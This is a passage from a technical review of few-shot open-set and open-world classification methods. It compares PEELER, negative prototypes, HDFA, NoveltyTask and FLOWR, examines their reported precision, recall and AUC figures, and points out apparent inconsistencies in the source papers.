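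For example, suppose the prototypes lie at 0, 4 and 8 on a line and $T$ subtracts the mean of the set, giving −4, 0 and 4. If an image at 1 replaces the prototype at 0, the sum of the distances is 1.3. If an image at −5 replaces it instead, the sum is 6.7. With this $T$, the sum is a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest prototype, whereas a learned $T$ can take the other classes in the task into account.

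PEELER and SnaTCHer both need a threshold, and one threshold may not suit every task. Huang and colleagues simulated 45,000 tasks with a PEELER-style classifier and found that the best threshold varied widely between 0 and 1 from task to task. Instead of a threshold, they use a small network that turns a task's five class prototypes into a "negative" prototype. The classifier rejects an image if it is more similar to the negative prototype than to any class prototype. The final version generates five negative prototypes and uses the one most similar to the image. Training uses pairs of tasks, with the known images of each task serving as novel images for the other.

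Huang and colleagues also report macro F1 over the five known classes and the novel class, which, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold. In one-shot tasks, PEELER scored 34 percent at a threshold of 0.3 and 41 percent at 0.7. A stronger classifier with PEELER's training reached 45 percent at its best setting, and negative prototypes reached 48 percent. Simply averaging the five class prototypes to get the negative prototype gave 46 percent, so the learned part adds only about 2 points. The version that scored 48 percent has an AUC of 72 percent, which makes its answers seem much better than they are.

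Nag and colleagues also try to avoid a hand-tuned threshold. In their method, ReFOCS, an encoder turns a photograph into an embedding (a list of features), and a decoder tries to reconstruct the exemplar of the photograph's class. An exemplar is a clean standard image of a class, such as the official drawing of a traffic sign. If a dataset has no exemplars, ReFOCS estimates them in feature space. For a novel image, the reconstruction should match none of the known exemplars. A small network then combines the reconstruction error, a modified embedding and the class probabilities into a probability that the image is novel.

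ReFOCS also gives more weight to typical examples when it computes a prototype. If the embeddings of two examples have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the exemplar's embedding, their weights are 60 and 40 percent. This somewhat reduces the effect of an unusual pose in a five-shot class, but not in a one-shot class.

### Hyperbolic augmentation

*Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment*, from 2025, returns to artificial novel classes but generates them from the known classes of the task. It places features in a hyperbolic space, represented as a ball. Volume in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits categories that branch like a tree. Classes near the centre are more generic or uncertain, and classes near the edge are more specific. The method, HDFA, works as follows:

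1. A network extracts features from the few examples and maps them into the ball.
2. HDFA estimates a distribution for each known class, starting from the average of its examples. Small networks then refine the estimate by computing the direction in which it should move. The process is continuous, so a numerical solver for differential equations carries it out.
3. For every pair of known classes, HDFA takes the difference between their distributions, refines it in the same way and adds it to one of the two. The result serves as an artificial novel class. Five known classes give ten artificial ones.
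4. A penalty keeps each artificial class closer to the centre than the two classes it came from, but not too close.
5. A distance-based classifier trains on the known and artificial classes together. Instead of sampling features from each distribution, HDFA minimises an upper bound on the loss that infinitely many samples would give.
6. An outer training loop adjusts the small networks so that the resulting classifier does well on held-out images.

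The table gives miniImageNet scores, in percent, from the HDFA paper. FEAT is a few-shot classifier not specially trained to reject unknown classes, and SnaTCHer-F is the version of SnaTCHer that uses FEAT's transformation.

| Method | One-shot accuracy | One-shot AUC | Five-shot accuracy | Five-shot AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prototypical networks | 64.0 | 51.8 | 80.1 | 60.4 |
| FEAT | 67.0 | 57.0 | 82.0 | 63.2 |
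| PEELER | 65.9 | 60.6 | 80.6 | 67.4 |
| SnaTCHer-F | 67.0 | 68.3 | 82.0 | 77.4 |
| Negative prototypes | 68.1 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 79.9 |
| ReFOCS | 66.4 | 70.7 | 82.4 | 76.8 |
| HDFA | 70.5 | 76.5 | 82.9 | 84.6 |

Five-shot accuracy stays between 80 and 83 percent, while AUC ranges from 60 to 85 percent, so almost all the progress has been in rejecting unknown classes. Going from one example per class to five raises accuracy by 12 to 16 points but AUC by only 6 to 9.

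The artificial novel classes seem to help, since an earlier hyperbolic method that augments only the known classes has AUCs of 74.4 and 81.5 percent, two to three points below HDFA's. The HDFA paper's claim to the best AUC on a second dataset, CIFAR-FS, is weaker. HDFA's five-shot AUC there is 83.0 percent, compared with 82.9 for plain FEAT. The paper's CIFAR-FS table omits two higher results that Huang and colleagues reported in 2022, 84.6 percent for negative prototypes and 86.5 percent for a version that also uses the meanings of the class names.

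HDFA's test procedure also treats the 75 images with the highest novelty scores as novel, and 75 is the true number of novel images. AUC doesn't depend on this cutoff, but precision and recall do, and their values would be hard to reproduce with a deployed camera trap because the number of novel moths is unknown.

### What newer networks change

The miniImageNet scores from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. They came from a small type of network, ResNet-12, which HDFA still uses, but networks pre-trained on very large image collections have overtaken it as a source of features. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Bhatti and colleagues, CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, kept over 60 percent of known images at a threshold that rejected 95 percent of novel ones, while an older network, ResNet-50, kept less than 16 percent. However, classes labeled novel may not be new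 to a network like CLIP, because its pre-training images probably included most everyday objects.

Near-identical statues of dwarfs are a harder test. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) uses a median of four photographs per statue and simulates a novel statue by removing all its photographs from the reference set. With features from DINOv3, a recent pre-trained network, AUC is 93 percent. At a threshold that accepts 90 percent of known statues, the system gives 22 percent of novel statues the name of a known one.

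Half of the test photographs show novel statues, so novel precision at this threshold is about 89 percent. If only 5 percent were novel and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 29 percent. Using the margin of the best match instead of its raw similarity reduces the share of novel statues wrongly accepted to about one in thirteen, so the choice of score still matters a lot with modern features.

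Models such as CLIP can also classify without example images, by comparing a photograph with a list of class names. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models reject photographs whose class is not on the list. Six models classified 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name missing. At thresholds that kept 95 percent of the correct answers, 46 to 58 percent of the accepted answers were correct. By the paper's counts, the models accepted 53 to 69 percent of the photographs whose class was missing, even with the best score for each model.

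This looks bad partly because the test is hard. A photograph of one dog breed may have to be told apart from dozens of other breeds on the list, and moths pose much the same problem. Simply adding many more names to the list made performance worse.

### Known-class accuracy and rejection

A better classifier for known classes might also be better at rejection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained three methods on standard small datasets with plenty of examples per class and found a correlation of 0.95 between known-class accuracy and AUC. They then used this link to improve a simple baseline, raising its accuracy with longer training, more varied training images and other standard techniques. They also replaced softmax confidence with the largest raw class score. The resulting baseline matched or beat specialised methods.

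The figure of 0.95 probably overstates the link, because it pools datasets of different difficulty. Handwritten digits, for example, are easy both to classify and to separate from unknown digits, so both scores are high. The ImageNet experiments are more informative because they tested every network on the same 1,000 known and 1,000 novel classes. Across different types of network, the correlation was 0.88 for novel classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

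Vaze and colleagues explain the link between accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones through calibration. A well-calibrated classifier has low confidence where it makes many errors, and more accurate networks should tend to be better calibrated. *Open-world machine learning* (2024) reviews a finding that classifiers tend to be as uncertain about the known images they get wrong as about novel ones. A more accurate classifier gets fewer known images wrong, which may also help explain the link.

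Later evidence is mixed:

- The six models of Miller and colleagues fit the pattern. Taking the best AUC for each, the correlation with accuracy is about 0.8. Their AUC leaves out misclassified known images, so those can't be the whole explanation. The link doesn't appear to hold for the object detectors they tested.
- *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports a seizure classifier with known-class accuracy between 55 and 74 percent. Its AUC on novel seizure types was 64 percent with the better of two scores listed and 55 percent with softmax confidence. This is what the link would predict, but one weak classifier doesn't test it.
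- In the few-shot table, FEAT and SnaTCHer-F have identical accuracy, but SnaTCHer-F's AUC is 11 points higher with one example and 14 points higher with five.

The FEAT comparison is the most relevant here. Accuracy seems to be a decent guide to rejection performance when comparing networks that use the same rejection score, but with few examples, the choice of score can affect rejection more than any difference visible in accuracy. A developer who has measured only known-class accuracy therefore doesn't know how well the classifier rejects unknown classes.

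### Varying the share of unknown classes

Few studies in this area report precision and recall separately for known and novel classes. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2024) do so in *Informed Decision-Making through Advancements in Open Set Recognition and Unknown Sample Detection*, using MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained on six of the ten classes, treated the other four as novel and averaged the results over 36 runs. The tests were not few-shot, because MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class.

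The table compares ordinary training with the paper's strongest combination of methods on MNIST. This combination adds a loss that pushes class means apart and pulls each class's examples together, and it uses OpenMax, an older method that recalibrates the class scores.

| Dataset and method | Known precision | Known recall | Novel precision | Novel recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, ordinary | 88% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
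| MNIST, combined | 98% | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 96% | 96% | 53% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, combined | 97% | 97% | 74% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 77% | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 81% | 81% | 63% | 63% |

These figures can't all be labeled correctly. The Fashion-MNIST test set has 6,000 known and 4,000 novel images. With a novel recall of 59 percent and a novel precision of 53 percent, the ordinary classifier must have flagged about 2,080 known images as novel. Known recall could then be at most 65 percent, but the reported figure is 96 percent. The known columns may come from a test on known images alone. In several rows, the paper's "overall" score is also lower than both the known and the novel score, which is impossible for the average that the text describes. The table is reasonable evidence that the new loss helps, but it doesn't show how much known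 recall falls at a given level of novel recall.

Mahdavi and Carvalho varied the share of novel classes only on Fashion-MNIST, where they reported only overall F1. They trained on eight, six or four of the ten classes, for an openness of 8, 16 or 27 percent. F1 fell for all five methods as openness rose. But the number of known classes also fell, the number of novel classes rose, and the base rate of novel examples rose from 20 to 60 percent, all at the same time.

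*Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns* (2021) removes one of these complications by keeping all ten digits as known classes and adding 2 to 47 classes of letters. Macro F1 again generally fell as the number of letter classes grew. But the number of novel images grew too, so part of the fall may come from the larger share of novel images.

*Distribution Networks for Open Set Learning* (2018) plots performance on known and novel MNIST digits separately. Both tended to improve as the number of known classes rose. This suggests that having more known classes can help a classifier reject unknown ones if it trains on many examples of each class, but it doesn't show that adding classes from five examples each would have the same effect.

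Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2023) argue in *Large Scale Open Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* that small, low-resolution datasets such as MNIST make it hard to judge how methods would work in the real world. Vaze and colleagues found that the choice of novel classes changed performance much more than openness did.

### Rejected classes that nobody adds

The standard few-shot test ends when the classifier rejects images as unknown. Nobody labels the rejected images, and the next task starts from scratch with different classes. The test therefore can't measure forgetting, the effect of a new class on the old ones, or precision and recall for novel classes in accommodation. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (2026) similarly criticizes open-set methods in general, which typically label an item "unknown" without giving it a new identity.

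In the 2018 MNIST study, most versions of the method had an F1 above 90 percent when all novel digits counted as one class. But when the method had to tell the novel digits apart, F1 was 77 percent for 7, 69 percent for 8 and 80 percent for 9.

Huang and colleagues' second test was somewhat closer to a deployed classifier, combining 64 classes that have many examples with five few-shot classes. With negative prototypes, AUC was 73 percent with one example per few-shot class and 77 percent with five. The researchers still supplied random examples of the five classes, so the classifier didn't have to find them itself.

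That difference could matter a lot. Suppose species A has its prototype at 0 on a line, photographs of a novel species D are spread evenly from 2 to 6, and the classifier flags everything beyond 4. If an expert labels only flagged photographs of D, the new prototype lands near 5. A nearest-prototype rule would then assign every photograph of D below 2.5, or one in eight, to species A. With randomly chosen examples, the prototype would be near 4, and the rule would classify almost all photographs of D correctly.

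## An experiment that varies how many items are flagged as novel

In NoveltyTask, an experiment by Varshney and colleagues, the classifier has to find its own examples of the new classes. It identifies who wrote a given Amazon product review, and each reviewer is a class. A reviewer corresponds to a moth species in the earlier examples, and a review to a photograph.

### How the experiment works

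The basic version goes through the four steps described earlier, with 100 known authors and 100 novel ones:

1. Training. The classifier learns from 50,000 reviews, 500 by each known author.
2. Detection. It receives 20,000 new reviews, 100 by each of the 200 authors, so half of them are novel. It ranks them by a confidence score and flags the least confident ones.
3. Feedback. It receives the true authors of the correctly flagged reviews only.
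4. Accommodation. After learning from the feedback, it names the authors of 100,000 further reviews, 500 by each author, and can't flag any of them.

The team ran the experiment with 1,000 flagged reviews, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000. Each run began from the same starting point, so the classifier with 10,000 flagged reviews had not been through nine earlier rounds of learning.

Fixing the number of flags makes it easy to compare scores on different scales. It also fits the common case where an expert only has time to check a certain number of items. Varshney and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, which they call AUC. This is a different measure from the AUC in the earlier sections, and it depends on the base rate.

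There are three ways of learning from the feedback:

- Retraining builds a new classifier from all 50,000 original reviews plus the feedback.
- Fine-tuning on feedback alone keeps the existing classifier, which has spare outputs for later authors, and continues its training on reviews by novel authors only.
- Replay also continues the training, but mixes in some of the original reviews. The number per known author is the largest number of feedback reviews for any one novel author. If that number is 95, the classifier trains on 95 of the 500 original reviews by each known author.

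The classifier is BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, with an added layer that assigns each author a probability. BERT-base is small by current standards, and a newer model might learn an author's style from fewer reviews, so the trends are probably more informative than the exact percentages.

### Six scores for choosing what to flag

The experiment compares six ways of ranking the reviews:

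- Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely known author.
- The mean of the other classes leaves out the most likely author, averages the other 99 probabilities and subtracts the result from one.
- Euclidean distance treats the 100 probabilities as coordinates. It flags the reviews that are furthest from the average of all reviews.
- Mahalanobis distance does the same, but adjusts for how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together.
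- The placeholder method trains the classifier with extra outputs for unknown authors, which should come second for every training review. It also blends the features of reviews by different known authors and uses the blends as artificial novel examples.
- The last score comes from a few-shot open-set method.

It is unclear which few-shot method the team used, because the main text cites SnaTCHer, by Jeong and colleagues, but the appendix describes PEELER, by Liu and colleagues, which rejects items differently.

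Maximum softmax probability, the simplest of the six scores, had the best overall detection performance. Vaze and colleagues similarly found that a well-trained simple baseline could match specialised methods. The results below use this score unless otherwise noted.

### Opposite trends in detection and accommodation

During detection, flagging more items as novel tends to raise known precision and lower novel precision, as probability theory predicts for a reasonably good novelty score. The paper plots these curves without listing the values, but its feedback counts allow a rough estimate of novel precision at 10,000 flags. The classifier correctly flagged between 55 and 95 reviews by each novel author, and between 76 and 85 for most of them, so between about 6,600 and 9,000 of the flags must have been correct.

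With 10,000 flags and 10,000 novel reviews, novel precision and novel recall are equal, so both are between 66 and 90 percent and probably close to 80. Known recall can't be higher than novel recall, because every missed novel review means one more false alarm among the 10,000 known reviews.

The next table shows accommodation after retraining, in percent.

| Flagged | Known precision | Known recall | Novel precision | Novel recall |
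|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 54.7 | 89.7 | 29.7 | 9.7 |
| 2,000 | 59.8 | 90.1 | 55.7 | 22.5 |
| 3,000 | 61.8 | 89.7 | 66.0 | 31.4 |
| 4,000 | 64.7 | 90.2 | 75.6 | 39.7 |
| 5,000 | 67.1 | 89.5 | 80.6 | 46.5 |
| 6,000 | 69.2 | 89.6 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| 7,000 | 70.9 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 56.0 |
| 8,000 | 71.1 | 89.2 | 84.9 | 58.6 |
| 9,000 | 73.2 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 61.9 |
| 10,000 | 73.9 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 64.0 |

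In accommodation, novel precision rises from 30 to 86 percent as more reviews are flagged. In detection, it fell because the additional flags included more false alarms. False alarms never enter the training data, so flagging more reviews can only add correct labels to it.

This also means that flagging too many items barely hurts the accommodation results, although it takes up expert time and lowers recall for known classes during detection.

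Known recall stays close to 90 percent in accommodation. The false alarms that lower it in detection disappear because the classifier can no longer flag reviews as novel, and retraining on all the original reviews evidently preserves its accuracy on the known authors. Known precision rises mainly because the classifier attributes fewer novel reviews to known authors.

Novel recall rises by 37 points between 1,000 and 5,000 flagged items but only 18 points between 5,000 and 10,000. The slowdown probably comes in part from more false alarms among later flags and from each additional review by the same author adding less information.

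The low novel precision at 1,000 flags is hard to interpret, because an author the classifier never predicts seems to count as having zero precision. In several runs fine-tuned on feedback alone, known precision is exactly 3.00, 2.00 or 1.00 percent while known recall is close to zero. With 100 known authors, the average precision would take these values if the classifier predicted only three, two or one of them, always correctly, and the rest counted as zero.

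If the classifier named only 30 of the 100 novel authors and all of those attributions were correct, its average novel precision would still be 30 percent. The real classifier surely makes some wrong attributions too, but the paper's averages don't show how many.

### Forgetting and replay

Fine-tuning on feedback alone causes severe catastrophic forgetting. The table compares its recall with that of replay, in percent.

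| Flagged | Feedback alone: known | Feedback alone: novel | Replay: known | Replay: novel |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 31.7 | 15.9 | 88.1 | 16.6 |
| 2,000 | 22.9 | 32.9 | 87.3 | 30.1 |
| 4,000 | 10.4 | 56.2 | 86.3 | 51.6 |
| 6,000 | 6.5 | 70.7 | 85.7 | 66.8 |
| 8,000 | 2.7 | 77.0 | 85.5 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 80.5 | 84.2 | 75.1 |

With 1,000 flags, fine-tuning on feedback alone reduces known recall to 32 percent, compared with 90 percent after retraining. With 10,000 flags, the fine-tuned classifier correctly attributes only 625 of the 50,000 reviews by known authors. The feedback contains no reviews by these authors, so fine-tuning never rewards the classifier for naming them. More feedback probably makes the problem worse because it means more of this training.

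Despite this, novel recall at 10,000 flags is higher than with either of the other methods, so a developer who checked only novel recall would pick the method that ruins the original classifier. Novel precision partly reveals the problem, because if the classifier attributes nearly every review to a novel author, only about 40 percent of those attributions are correct. The paper reports 51 percent because it averages precision over authors.

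The high novel recall also helps explain why retraining reaches only 64 percent. About 80 reviews per author seem to be enough to tell most of the novel authors apart when the classifier has almost stopped using the known names. But retraining also uses 500 reviews by each known author, which biases the classifier toward their names. If we treat the average precision as pooled, the retrained classifier's known precision and recall imply that it used a known name for roughly 60,000 of the 100,000 reviews, although known authors wrote only 50,000. The same calculation for replay gives about 50,000.

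Replay therefore seems to remove most of the bias towards known authors. At 10,000 flags, compared with retraining, it has these effects:

- Novel recall rises from 64 to 75 percent, and known precision from 74 to 85 percent.
- Known recall falls from 89 to 84 percent, and novel precision from 86 to 79 percent.

Overall F1 is 80.6 percent for replay and 78.2 percent for retraining, and replay also scores higher at the other nine numbers of flagged items. It also uses fewer original reviews, at most 95 per known author instead of 500.

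However, this comparison depends on half of the test reviews being novel. Compared with retraining, replay loses 4.9 points of known recall and gains 11.1 points of novel recall. If both recalls stayed the same in another stream, replay would name more reviews correctly only if more than about 31 percent of the reviews were novel. With 5 percent novel reviews, retraining would name 88 percent of all reviews correctly and replay 84 percent. Retraining may well be the better choice for a camera trap that rarely attracts unlisted moths, unless the trap is meant to find those moths.

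### More reviews per author

Varshney and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 and 500 detection reviews per author instead of 100. They kept the number of authors and the original training data the same. The table shows accommodation, in percent, when the classifier flags half of all detection reviews.

| Detection reviews per author | Flagged | Method | Known precision | Known recall | Novel precision | Novel recall |
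|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10,000 | Retraining | 73.9 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 64.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | Replay | 84.6 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| 200 | 20,000 | Retraining | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 78.6 |
| 200 | 20,000 | Replay | 87.5 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| 500 | 50,000 | Retraining | 88.5 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 92.2 |
| 500 | 50,000 | Replay | 91.2 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, novel recall rises from 64 to 92 percent, while known recall hardly changes. The choice between retraining and replay also matters less. Replay's lead in novel recall shrinks from 11 points to 6 and then to 1, and in the largest setting its known recall is also slightly higher than retraining's. This makes sense because replay's sample of original reviews grows with the feedback. Once any novel author has close to 500 feedback reviews, replay uses nearly all of the original data.

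More feedback doesn't reduce forgetting, though. When the classifier trains on feedback alone, known recall is 0.04 percent in the middle setting and rounds to zero in the largest one, while novel recall reaches 95 percent.

In the basic setting, the retrained classifier does worse on novel authors than on known ones. Varshney and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of training examples. The larger settings support that explanation, since novel recall exceeds known recall when the novel authors have hundreds of reviews each. The novel authors in this dataset may be a little easier to recognise, but there is no sign that a class is hard to learn just because it was added later.

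The paper also plots each novel author's F1 against the number of feedback reviews by that author in a single run, and authors with more reviews generally have higher F1. This is weaker evidence for the effect of feedback, since an author with an unusual style may be easier both to flag and to recognise later. Comparing the three settings largely avoids this problem, because the number of reviews changes for every author at once.

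With the number of flags fixed at 10,000, increasing the pool from 20,000 to 100,000 reviews raises novel recall from 64 to 71 percent with retraining and from 75 to 80 percent with replay. The flags then cover the least confident tenth of the pool instead of the least confident half, so they probably include fewer false alarms, and the same amount of checking yields more useful labels. An expert who can check only a fixed number of photographs might therefore get better results by letting them accumulate first, if the delay is acceptable.

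### Which results belong to which score

Each of the paper's results tables has six blocks of figures, one per score, with the names of the scores on separate lines. Each name probably belongs to the block above it, because the first block has no name above it and the last name has no block below it. The tables are easy to misread because the names look like headings for the blocks below them.

The table below shows both possibilities for retraining in the basic setting. The average overall F1 covers all ten numbers of flags.

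| Block | Name above | Name below | Average overall F1 | Novel recall at 10,000 flags |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | None | Mean of the other classes | 61.4 | 54.1 |
| 2 | Mean of the other classes | Euclidean distance | 47.5 | 38.1 |
| 3 | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | 68.5 | 62.1 |
| 4 | Mahalanobis distance | Maximum softmax probability | 68.3 | 64.0 |
| 5 | Maximum softmax probability | Placeholder method | 66.0 | 65.0 |
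| 6 | Placeholder method | Few-shot method | 67.1 | 61.9 |

Each name probably belongs to the block above it. According to the paper's text, maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance give the best results after retraining, and only this reading gives them the two highest averages, 68.5 and 68.3 percent. If the names were headings for the blocks below them, maximum softmax probability would come fourth.

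The second block's poor results are another clue that it reports Euclidean distance. A confident prediction gives one author a probability near one and the others almost zero, which puts it far from the average prediction. An uncertain prediction spreads its probability over many authors and lies closer to the average. Flagging the furthest reviews would therefore select the most confident predictions, when a detector should select the least confident. This clue is weaker than the text, because Mahalanobis distance as described has much the same problem, yet it does well whichever way the two names are assigned.

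If the names are read as headings, the placeholder method's results would belong to maximum softmax probability. With retraining, known precision would rise from 53.87 to 74.69 percent between 1,000 and 10,000 flags, and known recall would fall from 89.72 to 88.94 percent. Novel precision would rise from 17.00 to 85.24 percent and novel recall from 7.15 to 65.03 percent. With feedback alone, known recall would fall from 20.06 to 2.05 percent, while novel recall would reach 79.65 percent. Replay would end at 84.47 percent known recall and 75.36 percent novel recall. At 10,000 flags, all these figures are within about two points of the ones used here, so the main conclusions don't depend on how the names are read.

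The labels matter more for comparing the scores. Someone who takes the names as headings might assign the unnamed first block, with a novel recall of 54 percent, to the few-shot method, whose actual novel recall is probably 62 percent, close to the best scores. With retraining, the four best scores are within about three points of one another at 10,000 flags. Switching from retraining to replay adds 10 to 13 points for each of them, so if the score is decent, the learning method matters much more than which score is used.

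The mean of the other classes has a problem that relabelling can't solve. If the most likely author has probability $p$, the other 99 probabilities add up to $1-p$, so the score is

$$1 - \frac{1-p}{99}$$

This rises whenever $p$ rises, so flagging the reviews with the lowest scores should select exactly the same reviews as maximum softmax probability. But after retraining, its novel recall is 10 points lower at 10,000 flags and lower at every other number of flags in the basic setting. The gap also appears in both larger settings, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain it.

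The program probably didn't do what the paper describes. Rounding is one possibility, because all these scores lie between 0.99 and 1 and could easily end up tied. Whatever the cause, the result doesn't show that this score is a worse idea than maximum softmax probability.

The Euclidean results show what happens when detection is bad. With half the pool flagged and retraining, the number of detection reviews per author rises from 100 to 500, but novel recall rises only from 38 to 49 percent and novel precision stays at 40 percent. This is probably because the classifier never flags any reviews by many of the novel authors, and more data doesn't help with an author who is absent from the feedback. The four best scores all reach about 92 percent novel recall in the same setting.

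### What stays fixed

Every run has 100 novel authors. The "reported novelties" on the horizontal axis of the paper's plots are flagged reviews, not new classes. The rise in known precision from 55 to 74 percent therefore shows only that having more examples of the novel authors helps when the stream already contains 100 of them. It doesn't show that adding more classes improves known precision.

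The US defence research agency DARPA funded NoveltyTask through its SAIL-ON programme, which also has a protocol that does allow the number of classes to grow. In this protocol, *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)*, the classifier starts with K known classes and one answer for everything unknown. During testing, it groups novel items into clusters and adds each discovered class as a separate answer, so after D discoveries it has K+D+1 possible answers. The extra answer lets it reject items from classes it hasn't discovered yet, an option that NoveltyTask removes in accommodation. DARPA did not use this protocol in its own evaluation.

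NoveltyTask also gives every author the same number of reviews, so a system with a fairly good score can find dozens of reviews by every novel author. In moth data, where a few species dominate, a rare species might appear in only three photographs, and the classifier might flag none of them. Varshney and colleagues leave unequal numbers of reviews per author to future work.

Finally, most of the experiment isn't few-shot. At 10,000 flags in the basic setting, each novel author has between 55 and 95 labelled reviews. The runs with 1,000 flags come closest to few-shot, with at most ten labels per novel author on average. Novel recall in those runs is 10 percent with retraining and 17 percent with replay. Both are well above the 0.5 percent expected from guessing among 200 names, but far too low for most uses.

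Even these figures may be a poor guide to five-shot learning. Some authors could have 30 labels and others none with the same average, and the paper doesn't report the distribution at 1,000 flags. All three learning methods also adjust the network itself, which is difficult with so few examples, so a method that only adds prototypes might do better.

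## Simulated deployment with one label after each prediction

In NoveltyTask, the classifier gets labels only for the novel items it flagged. In *Bayesian Embeddings for Few-Shot Open World Recognition* (Willes, Harrison and colleagues, 2021), the classifier, FLOWR, gets the true label after every prediction. It receives photographs one at a time and either assigns each to a class it has already seen or outputs "novel". It then updates itself with the label before the next photograph arrives.

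A moth species that FLOWR mistakes for a listed one therefore still gets its first labelled example. This makes the test a best case for learning new classes, because the classifier receives the label even when it fails to detect a novelty. The test is less realistic as a deployment, since an expert who labels every photograph immediately has little use for the classifier's answers. Willes and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic stream would leave some items unlabelled.

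### Gaussian classes and a shared prior

A network turns each photograph into 64 features. Like PEELER, FLOWR models each class as a Gaussian in feature space, but it also tracks the uncertainty in the class's centre. It assumes that all class centres come from one Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and that the features of a class's photographs scatter around its centre with covariance $\Sigma_\epsilon$.

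The shared Gaussian, which FLOWR learns during training, acts as a prior. It describes what photographs of a class that FLOWR hasn't met might look like, and it is the starting point for every new class. For each class $n$, FLOWR stores a matrix $\Lambda_n$, which measures its certainty about the centre, and a vector $q_n$. They start at

$$\Lambda_n = \Sigma_0^{-1}, \qquad q_n = \Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0$$

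When a photograph $x$ with features $\phi(x)$ turns out to belong to class $n$, FLOWR updates both:

$$\Lambda_n \leftarrow \Lambda_n + \Sigma_\epsilon^{-1}, \qquad q_n \leftarrow q_n + \Sigma_\epsilon^{-1}\phi(x)$$

The estimated centre is $\Lambda_n^{-1}q_n$. FLOWR models the next photograph of the class as a draw from a Gaussian with this centre and covariance $\Lambda_n^{-1} + \Sigma_\epsilon$.

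Suppose there is only one feature, the shared Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 4, and photographs scatter around their class centre with variance 0.5. The first photograph of species C lies at 3. Then $\Lambda$ rises from 0.25 to 2.25 and $q$ from 0 to 6, so the estimated centre is 2.67, whereas a one-shot prototype would lie at 3. FLOWR's predictive variance for the next photograph of C falls from 4.5 before any labels to 0.94 after one and 0.55 after ten.

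As with prototypes, these updates are cheap and leave the network unchanged during the stream.

### The prior probability of an unseen class

To classify a photograph, FLOWR multiplies how well the photograph fits each class by the prior probability of that class, then divides by the sum of these products. The prior is a Chinese restaurant process, which gives higher probability to classes that already have more photographs, but leaves some probability for a new class. It sets no limit on the number of classes.

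Suppose FLOWR has counted $k$ labelled photographs of $N$ classes, including $k_n$ of class $n$. The next photograph belongs to class $n$ with prior probability

$$\frac{k_n - a}{k + b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are parameters. Willes and colleagues print the probability of a new class as $(a + bN)/(k+b)$, which appears to swap the two parameters. The probabilities of the existing classes add up to $(k - aN)/(k+b)$, so the total is one only if a new class gets

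$$\frac{b + aN}{k + b}$$

*On financial applications of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet distribution* (2015) gives the formula in this second form.

With $a = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, $b = 1$, ten classes and 100 photographs, the prior probability of a new class is 6/101, or about 5.9 percent. If the ten classes have ten photographs each, each has a prior of 9.4 percent. The printed formula would give a new class 10.4 percent, and the probabilities would add up to 104.5 percent. This error may exist only in the text. If it is also in the program, it would be easy to miss because FLOWR divides by the total, but the prior for a new class would be about 10 percent instead of 5.9.

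In the one-feature example, suppose species A has ten photographs and an estimated centre of 3. If FLOWR only had to choose between A and an unseen class, it would combine the prior and the Gaussians to give a photograph at 3 a 92 percent probability of belonging to A, and a photograph at 6 a 94 percent probability of belonging to the unseen class. The shared Gaussian is much wider than A's, so it has a higher density far from A's centre. This avoids the overconfidence of softmax far from every known class.

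The prior also favours classes that have appeared often. A class with 30 photographs gets 59 times the prior of a class with one. This could suit moth data, where a few species dominate, but it makes a rare new species harder to recognise. It has no advantage in the experiments because every class has equally many images in the stream. In one comparison, replacing the restaurant process with equal probabilities raised recall for novel classes from 39 to 42 percent and slightly worsened detection.

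### Streams that start with ten classes

Willes and colleagues used MiniImageNet and TieredImageNet, a larger dataset with 608 classes, whose test classes differ more in meaning from its training classes than MiniImageNet's do. In the small-context setting, the classifier starts with one to ten labelled images for each of ten known classes. It then receives a shuffled stream of 150 images, with ten new images of each known class and ten of each of five novel classes. They averaged the results over 1,000 streams.

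The paper reports accuracy, which here is recall, separately for the two groups. For the first image of a novel class, the right answer is "novel", and for later images it is the name of the class.

The table gives both recalls and the H-measure, a score for novelty detection that is 0 percent for guessing and 100 percent for perfect detection. Every method uses the same type of pre-training. The Extreme Value Machine is an older open-world classifier that models how far the examples of each class lie from those of other classes.

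| Method | Tiered: known | Tiered: novel | Tiered: H | Mini: known | Mini: novel | Mini: H |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest class mean | 49.3 | 33.7 | 0.4 | 32.1 | 18.3 | 8.1 |
| Prototypical networks | 54.9 | 35.7 | 0.5 | 40.6 | 23.5 | 1.6 |
| PEELER | 44.8 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 1.1 |
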